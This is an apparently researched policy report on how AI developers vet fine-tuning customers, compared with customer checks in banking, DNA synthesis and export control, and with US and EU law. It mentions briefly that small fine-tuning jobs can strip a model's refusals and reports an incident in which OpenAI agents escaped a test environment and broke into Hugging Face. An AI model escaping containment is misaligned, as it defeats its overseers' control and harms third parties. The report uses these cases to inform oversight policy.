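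A way to report harm matters more, because a complaint is the only item in the table that the borrower initiates. At present a borrower would naturally complain to the lender, which might treat the case as one odd answer. If lenders had to pass these complaints to Microsoft, the model's provider, it could compare them across customers. One complaint from each of thirty lenders might reveal a fault in the base model or the tuning method that no single lender could detect. Borrowers' details would have to be removed from the reports, and most reports would probably concern something other than such a fault.

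A provider could argue that none of this is its job, because companies that serve the public have reputations to lose and legal duties of their own, and EU law can treat a company that changes a model enough as a provider itself. This argument is strong for banks and hospitals. They employ people who can recognize bad advice, regulators already watch them, and a provider in another country would be a poor judge of lending practice. The argument is weaker for a two-person company with a school app, which has little reputation to lose and may have nobody who can test a model.

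Even a careful bank can only act on a risk it knows about. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* argues that most well-meaning developers probably don't know that tuning has made their model less safe. Legal duties may persuade the bank to fix its assistant after the first lawsuit, but by then the assistant could have advised hundreds of people to borrow more. The provider knows about the risk before tuning starts, and it already pays for tests of the finished model. Sharing the detailed results with the customer would cost it very little, though they might also show dishonest customers how close they had come to passing.

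## Customer checks in banking, DNA synthesis and export control

Banks, makers of synthetic DNA and exporters of sensitive goods were checking customers before anyone sold access to large language models. Governments have written rules for them, and researchers have posed as customers to find out whether companies follow such rules. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a fine-tuning service. Because the evidence from these trades is about money, DNA and computer chips, it can show how customer checks tend to fail but not how often people misuse fine-tuned models.

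### Banks and the people behind a company

A US bank that opens an account for a person must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. People can hide behind companies, so the bank must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under US rules, these are anyone who owns at least 25%, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs the business. If Anna owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the bank's customer, her share is 30%, so the bank needs her name. If five people own 20% each, the bank needs only the name of a person who runs the business.

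Even this imperfect rule goes further than the lists of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask organisations to supply, which don't mention shareholders.

A bank must also keep monitoring the account. If a flower shop that normally deposits $15,000 a month starts receiving $400,000 from abroad, software raises an alert and an employee looks for an explanation, such as the sale of the shop's premises. If nothing explains the money, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the US Treasury, usually within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) uses banking as a model for controlling biological AI tools. It argues that both identity checks and monitoring are necessary, because checks at the start miss gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't establish who is responsible.

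These reports are secret, which is an important difference from fine-tuning. Microsoft tells Azure customers about failed jobs and confirmed abuse, which warns dishonest customers as well as honest ones. A bank can stay silent because it has passed the matter to investigators, but a model provider with nobody to report to would have to choose between warning a suspect and saying nothing while the suspect carries on.

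### What happened when researchers posed as customers

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards on money laundering. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from a British security think tank, explains that reviewers assess each country's compliance about every ten years. The standards also cover firms that set up companies for clients. A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, can hide a criminal's money if nobody records who owns it.

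For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested company formation firms by sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries, asking for help in setting up a company. Sharman wrote in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) that the team used 21 invented identities, some of which should have raised suspicion. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity document at all. Firms asked for documents less often when the supposed customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

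Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The researchers had emailed the firms, randomly varying whether the message mentioned international law, penalties or proper conduct. Firms in the wealthy countries of the OECD complied less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded when an email invoked international law. One plausible reason is that wealthy countries had spent years pressing the havens to comply while focusing less on firms at home.

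These experiments measured what firms asked for in their replies, not whether a bank would later have accepted the resulting company as a customer. The results are still a warning for AI developers, because a registration number is one of the main things they ask businesses for. A developer that accepts registration as proof of a real customer relies partly on firms like these having asked the right questions.

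### Does checking bank customers reduce crime?

The best-known estimate of how well anti-money-laundering rules work comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

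Pol acknowledged that the data were poorly validated. The total amount of criminal money is the least reliable figure, because criminals don't report it. But even if the true total were only $1 trillion, the authorities would be intercepting just 0.3% of it, so a better estimate would probably not show that the rules are effective.

A stronger objection is that bank checks can have benefits besides intercepting money. A bank's records can help convict a drug dealer whose money is long gone, and some criminals may never open an account because they expect questions. Neither benefit would raise the interception figure, just as abusers who never apply for fine-tuning don't appear in a provider's count of refusals. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the US regime as complicated, expensive and apparently far from effective, but they stress that its effectiveness is hard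 to measure and propose improving it rather than abandoning it.

The interception rate is a poor guide to fine-tuning. Banks look for illegal payments among an enormous number of legal ones, and a payment they miss does limited harm. A provider of frontier fine-tuning has far fewer customers, and missing a malicious one could matter much more. The cost of the checks is a more relevant comparison, because banks and other businesses have spent heavily on them for decades and no one can say convincingly how much crime they prevent. Fine-tuning providers could easily spend money on checks with equally uncertain benefits, though on a smaller scale.

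### Screening DNA orders and the people who place them

Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and some make it on site with benchtop machines. Most orders are harmless, but a few contain sequences of concern, which could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Suppliers therefore check both the sequence and the customer.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules issued in 2024: a US framework, UK guidance, an international standard and the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Under all four, suppliers must verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier must also establish that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. Most customers never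 order such sequences, so they go through only the identity check.

The extra checks resemble Anthropic's checks for cyber work. A supplier may look for publications, a profile on an institution's website, a research grant or a permit to handle the pathogen. It may also ask a biosafety officer, who oversees the safety of an institution's biological work, to approve the project. The UK guidance and the industry protocol call for a government ID when an order contains a sequence of concern, but the international standard does not mention ID.

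Fine-tuning has close counterparts to most of these steps.

| Step | DNA supplier | Fine-tuning provider |
|---|---|---|
| Check on every customer | Name, organisation and contact details | Account details, and sometimes an identity document |
| Check on the material | Compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones | Scans the training data for harmful content |
| When the material raises a concern | Investigates the customer and the intended use | On Azure, the job fails |
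| When the customer is buying for others | Asks the reseller to verify the final recipient | Depends on the provider's terms and approval process |

The most useful lesson is in the third row, which shows that DNA suppliers respond to a worrying order by finding out more about the customer. Under that method, the violent examples that stopped Ayala's job on Azure would have led to questions about her organisation and project, and a reviewer could then have allowed the job. A provider using this method could limit the most thorough checks to the few customers whose files raise concerns.

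The method depends on recognising a worrying file, which is harder than recognising the gene of a known virus. Qi and colleagues' ten examples without openly harmful content would have looked like an ordinary file. DNA suppliers are starting to have the same problem. Gammack, a supplier, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing sequences with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its dangerous function. DNA suppliers also can't take back what they have shipped, whereas a provider can withdraw a model it hosts.

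### Why checking a stated use is difficult

Customers often tell DNA suppliers only that an order is for "research purposes". More detail doesn't always help. At a workshop that Carter and colleagues describe, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering struggled to assess sequences from several organisms, since an expert in one pathogen may know little about another. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* found that nobody had defined what counts as a legitimate end use, so suppliers decided case by case. Smaller suppliers may be unable to afford the expertise this takes.

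Evidence that works well in one country can also mislead in another. Some researchers at established universities in sub-Saharan Africa use personal email addresses, so a rule like Microsoft's 2023 ban on such addresses would shut them out. The designers of one screening form planned to require institutional approval from established laboratories, but changed the form to accept other evidence after learning that some highly reputable laboratories had no formal approval process.

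The form's designers responded by asking for several kinds of evidence instead of relying on what customers wrote. If a hospital wanted to tune a model on medical notes, a fine-tuning provider could likewise accept an ethics committee's approval, a research grant or a record of earlier projects, and compare each with the training data. These checks would still take time, although Carter and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists matched human experts at about a tenth of the cost.

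### From an honour system to a US requirement

Screening by DNA suppliers has mostly been voluntary. Gammack calls the industry protocol "largely an honor system" and points out that companies that skip screening may win the orders that others turn away. In a test that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. Suppliers may have improved since then, but the result shows why outsiders learn little from a company's promise to screen.

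The United States tightened its rules on DNA synthesis in November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy that replaces the 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write standards and test both suppliers and their screening software.

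A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give buyers a reason to avoid careless suppliers, so the government doesn't have to regulate every supplier directly.

Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports a further concern from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy old machines back, but the policy doesn't require them to. Customer checks for AI fine-tuning would similarly miss open models that people have already downloaded.

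Two bills in Congress could extend the duty to the whole US market. One, the Senate's S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require every supplier to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress for such a law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace orders.

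Even with a national law, customers could take their orders to countries with looser rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns of this and puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Large cloud customers could put similar pressure on fine-tuning providers, but only if they cared how those providers vetted their other customers.

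*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a biosecurity goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers. It also sets a target of 90% recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests, without the public learning enough to work out which suppliers might let an order through. Fine-tuning providers could likewise publish a figure for the whole industry without naming the weakest service.

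Testing the customer checks will be harder than testing the sequence checks. Carter and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that customer-screening standards were not yet settled enough for anyone to certify that a supplier met them. They suggested starting with a short list of warning signs that every supplier should follow up, such as an anonymous customer, a request for delivery to a home address or a name on the UN sanctions list. Fine-tuning would need its own list, since working from home is a much weaker warning sign when a customer is buying software.

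### Export control and the final user

To determine whether a sale needs a government licence, US export rules require the seller to consider what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. In export law, the end user is whoever finally receives and uses the goods, which may not be the company that pays for them. Exporters also check the names in a deal against lists of restricted parties, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. Sales to organisations on that list require a licence even for some goods that other buyers can get without one.

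The department also publishes warning signs, such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, turns down the installation that normally comes with it, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. Another is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter has to resolve such doubts before shipping and can't protect itself by choosing not to ask, because the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

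A fine-tuning provider could write a similar list. It might include a training file that doesn't fit the customer's business, or a customer who pays for a tuned model but never tests whether it does the job they said it was for. Neither proves bad intent, but each is specific enough for an employee to ask about.

Two recent cases show how people get around the checks. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their recipients. In July 2025, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought under another name, and some employees of Cadence's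 Chinese subsidiary knew this.

In the Cadence case, employees hid the real customer's identity from the company's compliance staff, so a better list would not have helped. AI companies face the same risk from account managers who help decide which customers get special access. Prosecutors announce only the cases they discover, so neither case shows what share of restricted goods gets through.

A customer's use is easier to monitor with hosted fine-tuning than with chip exports. A chip seller may need an inspector to visit a warehouse and confirm that the chips are still there, whereas the provider of a tuned model runs every request itself and can see what the model is doing unless it has agreed not to look. But the provider can't easily see who uses the customer's product, and a customer could resell access much as a distributor resells chips. The nearest equivalent to an end-use check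 would be contract terms on resale, and questions to the customer when a tuned model's traffic suddenly changes.

### Applying the same idea to cloud computing

A ban on exporting chips doesn't prevent a foreign company from renting them in a US data centre. A 2023 proposal called for the US government to make cloud providers check customers much as banks do, but only customers using enough computing power to develop frontier models. It argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, since a provider can suspend access at any time.

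BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that under such a scheme cloud providers would keep records, draw up a risk profile of each customer, and tell the government about suspicious activity, such as a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. The government could then order the providers to stop serving a developer that broke the rules.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement came from a 2023 presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks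 rested on an older order from 2021. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, so cloud companies are not bound by it.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would have done little about hosted fine-tuning. It defined infrastructure mainly as services where customers can run software they choose, so a service that tunes a model with the provider's software might not have counted. The reporting duty covered large training runs, and a threshold designed for those would not have applied to a job as small as Qi and colleagues' attack. The identity checks would have been more useful against a foreign customer who rented chips to retrain a downloaded model without involving a model provider.

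*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adding audits after the fact, arguing that enforcement without verification invites people to evade the rules in secret. Most proposals for vetting AI customers lack this step. They focus more on what the provider should ask than on who would check that it asked.

### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

Universities already know a good deal about their scientists. Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply through their employers to use biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity and purpose, and the company or laboratory hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust. More dangerous tools would require a higher level of trust in the institution. The proposal covers access to hosted models in general and does not set separate rules for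 fine-tuning.

The host would then compare the tool's output with the user's stated purpose. If a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generated sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue. The same output from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would prompt a closer investigation. A person would have to approve any suspension. If an institution repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool, the host could cut off the whole institution.

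NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also recommends basing access levels on a tool's risk, with criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate. It sensibly notes that controlling access is useful partly because it lets the host oversee what happens afterwards.

US rules on dangerous pathogens already work similarly. The government decides which agents to control and runs security checks on individuals, while laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control access day to day. Universities also check visitors and research partners against export-control lists. In both cases, the government can penalise institutions that are careless.

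The idea would suit a university laboratory that wants to fine-tune a biology model, because a biosafety committee could examine the training data as part of a project it already supervises. It would suit a bank or a games company much less, because neither has an outside committee that reviews its use of AI. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an established institution could sponsor a small firm, or that a new kind of organisation could vouch for small firms for a fee. The fee is worrying because, in the shell-company experiments, firms paid to set up companies often failed to ask who their customers were. A paid sponsor would need to face a penalty for a bad decision, such as losing the right to vouch for anyone else.

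The proposal's designers acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution, that no access system fully solves the problem of malicious insiders, and that open models bypass the arrangement entirely. They expect it to work best against people acting alone.

### What AI access lacks

Banks, exporters and DNA suppliers make mistakes when they vet customers, but outsiders can check their work. The table compares their position in the United States with that of companies offering hosted fine-tuning.

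| | Duty to check customers | Who oversees the checker | Records that leave the company | Penalty for careless checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Required by law | Bank regulators and the Treasury | Suspicious-activity reports | Fines and prosecution |
| Exporters | Required in effect, because selling to the wrong party is illegal | Commerce Department | Licence applications, which name the user | Fines and prosecution |
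| DNA suppliers, from October 2027 | Required to sell to federally funded laboratories | NIST, with the agencies that fund research | Reports of flagged orders | Possible loss of those customers, who risk their own funding |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Mostly the provider's own policy | No dedicated regulator | Whatever the provider chooses to report | Mainly damage to its reputation |

General laws still apply to AI companies. For instance, they can't knowingly serve customers under US sanctions, and a tuned model could count as a controlled export in some circumstances. But a ban on certain customers is much narrower than a duty to understand all of them, and a provider can comply with such a ban by checking names against a list.

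Penalties affect how seriously a company takes its customer checks. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to monitor its customers properly. An AI developer that approved a dangerous fine-tuning customer would face no comparable fine for the careless approval itself. But heavy penalties can also make a company refuse anyone slightly unusual, because it is fined for accepting a bad customer and loses little by turning away a good one. A rule for fine-tuning would therefore need to punish failures to check, not every wrong decision.

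Shared records would help providers recognize customers whom other providers have refused. Banks report suspicions to the government and can share some information with each other. Feldman and colleagues propose a registry of people and institutions that have lost access to biological tools, limited to cases with objective grounds such as a confirmed false statement. That limit matters because a shared list also spreads mistakes. If OpenAI had sent every other provider the names of the people affected by its verification fault in Daybreak Blue, one company's error could have shut them out everywhere. Any such list would need a reliable way to correct entries and someone outside the listing company to hear appeals.

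Independent testing would probably be the cheapest practice to copy. NIST plans to test DNA suppliers, and the shell-company researchers needed little more than email and invented customers. With the agreement of fine-tuning providers, a government body could apply to them as a mixture of real and fictional companies and count how many of each they accepted. A few hundred applications would give a better idea of how well vetting works than anything providers have published.

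## Who enforces the conditions

A customer that lies on its application breaks its contract with the developer or cloud platform, and either company can cut off its access the same day. If a developer approves a customer carelessly, however, it has usually broken no contract and, in most places, no specific law. The table lists who can act at each level.

| Level | Who can act | Against whom | Main evidence | Penalty |
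|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's terms | The developer | The customer | Application, training data, usage logs | Suspension, a ban, a claim for costs |
| Cloud platform's terms | The platform | The customer | Account records and usage on that platform | Loss of one model or the whole service |
| Safety framework | California's attorney general | The developer | What the company promised and what it did | Up to $1 million per violation |
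| Courts | Anyone with a legal claim | Customer, thief or developer | Whatever the parties can obtain | Damages and court orders |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model's provider | Documents and test results from the provider | Fines |

### What a contract can do

A developer can enforce its contract quickly because it can act on its own logs without first proving anything to a judge. A customer who disagrees has to appeal or sue. Going to court is much slower. Microsoft, for example, took about five months just to sue over the theft of its customers' keys.

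A ban hurts some customers much more than others. A hospital may lose a product built on its tuned model. Someone who spent 20 cents removing a model's refusals loses almost nothing, so the threat of a ban mainly deters the customers who were least likely to cause trouble.

A contract also allows the developer to act on a violation but doesn't require it to. The developer can overlook a violation by a customer that pays well, and the people harmed can't make it act because they aren't parties to the contract. For example, a borrower who gets bad advice from a lender's fine-tuned assistant can't make Microsoft close the lender's account.

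On a cloud platform, the developer has even less control, because it depends on the platform to notice violations. If AWS were lax about monitoring Bedrock, Anthropic would have to rely on its agreement with AWS, and outsiders don't know how much Anthropic can demand under it.

Once a customer has downloaded a model, a licence is almost the only tool the developer has left. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025), which sets out NVIDIA's safety policy, lists licence agreements as one way to bar prohibited uses. For misuse detected after release, it also describes reducing access, returning to an earlier version and withdrawing the model. These last three measures work well only while the company still controls the copy.

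### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 50% means that a framework addresses a criterion moderately well, and 0% means that the framework doesn't mention it. The low overall scores, from 8% to 34%, partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard.

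At least three of the frameworks relate to customer checks or fine-tuning, and NVIDIA's mentions both. The evaluators scored safeguards in groups, so each score in the table covers more than the measure listed beside it.

| Company and group of safeguards | Relevant measure | Precisely defined | Proof that it is enough | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, security | Customer checks and limits on fine-tuning | 50% | 0% | 0% |
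| NVIDIA, misuse | Customer checks | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI, misuse | Access only for trusted users | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon, misuse | Models trained to resist malicious fine-tuning | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The other companies did no better on safeguards against misuse. None of the twelve scored above 50% for defining those safeguards or above 25% for proving that they are enough. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above zero for outside verification.

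NVIDIA's promises are narrower than they appear in the table. Its customer checks are for "users with high output needs". These checks might catch a company copying a model through millions of requests, but Qi and colleagues' attack needed only ten examples. The limit on fine-tuning addresses such attacks more directly. NVIDIA says it will restrict "at-will fine tuning" without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning tool, so that customers have fewer ways to train a model on dangerous tasks or reduce its refusals.

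But that limit covers only frontier models, which NVIDIA defines as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model that only matched them wouldn't count. NVIDIA also said in August 2025 that it wasn't developing any frontier models, so the promise may never have applied to a real customer.

OpenAI's framework gives vetting a bigger role, though it concerns access in general rather than fine-tuning. Before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Since "one or more" of these arguments will do, OpenAI could in principle release a model based on customer vetting alone, with no other safeguard if it misjudged a customer.

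OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues still object that this makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

Amazon's technical measure would protect honest customers and stop dishonest ones. But it is hard to reconcile with Nova Forge, which lets customers start from a checkpoint saved before the model finished its safety training.

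The evaluators scored only companies' written policies, so a company with strict checks and a vague document scores badly. Their scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework, and they disclosed this. Their most useful finding here is that most companies qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise.

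### What US law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to vet fine-tuning customers, but it could penalise a developer that promised to and didn't. Suppose one company writes that it will verify the identity of every fine-tuning customer, and another writes that it will apply "appropriate access controls". If both then admit a customer without checking any documents, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the second's vaguer wording. SB 53's penalties are also small compared with TD Bank's penalty of about $3 billion.

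The law's reporting duty is narrow too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, explain that OpenAI didn't have to report this under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. If so, a developer that caught an approved customer fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, and banned the customer before anyone got hurt, would probably not have to report it, and regulators would miss the cases that reveal most about whether vetting works.

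No federal or state law in force appears to require a developer to vet fine-tuning customers. A proposed federal rule on cloud customers never took effect. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois regulates employers' use of AI in hiring, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but neither law covers how a developer chooses its customers. Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. Those audits would cover vetting only if the final law or the developer's own framework put customer checks within the audit's scope.

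### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and places it on the European market. The Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone else modifies the model, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. Under them, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

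Customers of closed models rarely know that figure. If a company can't estimate it, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk (in practice, one of the most capable) is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes very roughly six operations per weight for each token, so

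operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens processed

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so the table is based on an assumed size of one trillion weights. The other assumptions are that the lender's 6,000 support chats average 1,000 tokens each and that the job runs through them three times.

| Job | Tokens processed | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with ten harmful examples | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 22 million times |
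| The lender's support chats | 18 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 31,000 times |
| Harvey's case law, read once | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 56 times |

Even if the model were ten times larger, Harvey's job would use less than a fifth of the computing power needed to make Harvey a provider. Harvey also wouldn't become a provider if OpenAI did the training as the model's developer, because later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify because the customer chooses the data and the developer runs the job, but at these sizes the customer stays below the threshold whoever counts as doing the training.

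The threshold exempts a hospital or a games company from paperwork meant for the makers of frontier models. A company that crosses it normally has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

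Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though, since the smallest job in the table is meant to remove a model's refusals. In principle the European Commission could look beyond computing power. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the test for a significant change as case by case, and a model without refusals arguably carries more systemic risk. But the Commission names the one-third threshold as the specific trigger in its *General FAQ* and says that most fine-tuning won't meet it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

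That leaves the original developer as the company that EU law can reach. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to test it, assess and reduce the risks from its use, and report serious incidents. The Commission's summary of these duties doesn't mention vetting customers, but a developer that sells fine-tuning of such a model would struggle to argue that it had assessed those risks if it ignored what customers might train the model to do.

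### What the Commission can enforce

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission promised that for the first year it would work with companies that had signed its code of practice rather than treat every gap as a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties fully. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced one over fine-tuning.

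Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. These include most of the closed models that customers have been able to tune. OpenAI will remove two of them, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, from its own platform months before that deadline, although a cloud platform may keep them longer. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began. The Commission's powers therefore apply most directly to the invitation-only tuning of GPT-5, where OpenAI and Microsoft already choose their customers most carefully.

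### Auditing the vetting

Outside auditors could check whether a developer follows its own rules, but developers currently decide most of what auditors see. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such terms might be acceptable for a single incident, but an audit of vetting would be nearly useless if the developer chose which customers the auditor could ask about.

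None of the twelve frameworks commits the company not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored did promise a yearly outside review of whether the company was following it, and G42 promised yearly external audits. NVIDIA's framework, the one that names both customer checks and limits on fine-tuning, doesn't mention auditors.

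An auditor of vetting would need different access from one who tests a model. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors who measured whether a model treated two groups equally gained more from extra queries and computing power than from access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive when a developer might have passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. These experiments mostly used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none involved customer checks, but the distinction seems to apply to vetting too. Auditors could test vetting with invented applicants, as in the test of company formation firms, without inside access, but they would need the developer's records to find out whether staff read the applications they approved.

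An auditor needn't check many records. If it picked 300 approvals at random and found that staff had followed the rules in every one, it could be about 95% confident that staff broke the rules in fewer than 1% of all approvals. It would have to draw the sample from the complete list of approvals, including those of customers the developer had since banned. An evaluator working inside the company could do this most easily, but would depend most on the company's goodwill.

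A developer could report each year how many organisations applied to fine-tune a model, how many it refused and on what grounds, and how many it later removed. Publishing these figures would cost less than an audit. The grounds matter because a high refusal rate could come from careful reviewers or from a faulty document scanner. If a programme has only a few dozen customers, reporting a single removal might reveal who the customer was, so the developer might have to combine figures from several years or programmes. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act appears to require such figures.

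### When a vetted customer does harm

Suppose a company tells a developer that it tests security for clients, passes the developer's checks, then tunes a model to write ransomware and shuts down a hospital. The developer can ban the company and claim its costs under the contract, but it will recover them only if the company can pay. California could fine the developer if the developer broke its own framework. If the hospital is in Europe and the model carries systemic risk, the European Commission could ask whether the developer had assessed this kind of misuse.

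The hospital itself would have to sue. It has no contract with the developer, so it would probably need to persuade a court that the developer owed strangers a duty of care, that the approval was careless, and that a proper check would have prevented the attack. The last point would be hard to prove if the attackers could have done the same with a downloaded model. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over chatbot-related harm, but no public case appears to be about a developer's decision to let a customer fine-tune a model.

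The developer's own files would be the hospital's best evidence. If a company registered a month earlier had claimed years of security work in its application, that would look very bad for the developer in court. A developer that had asked no questions would have no such file, although the hospital could argue that not asking was careless. Until a court or legislature decides what a reasonable check involves, a developer can't be sure whether asking more questions reduces its legal risk or adds to it.

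## Who is left out, and who decides

A developer may have to answer to a regulator or a court for approving a dangerous customer, but it rarely has to answer to anyone for refusing an honest one, which is probably a much more common mistake. In the worked example, a fairly accurate review turned away about 31 honest applicants for every dangerous one. Critics of trusted-access tiers ask which honest applicants are refused and whether anyone outside the company can correct the decision.

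### Small companies without an account team

*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, describes a start-up's request to switch off Azure's guardrails. The start-up didn't have the account team that Microsoft normally requires for this. It had already set the filters to block only the most severe content, but they still blocked a prompt after staff had removed everything that might be misread. The problem was likely to recur because the start-up's product has to process sensitive data. Microsoft refused the request, gave only "Unmanaged" as its reason, and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status at the time.

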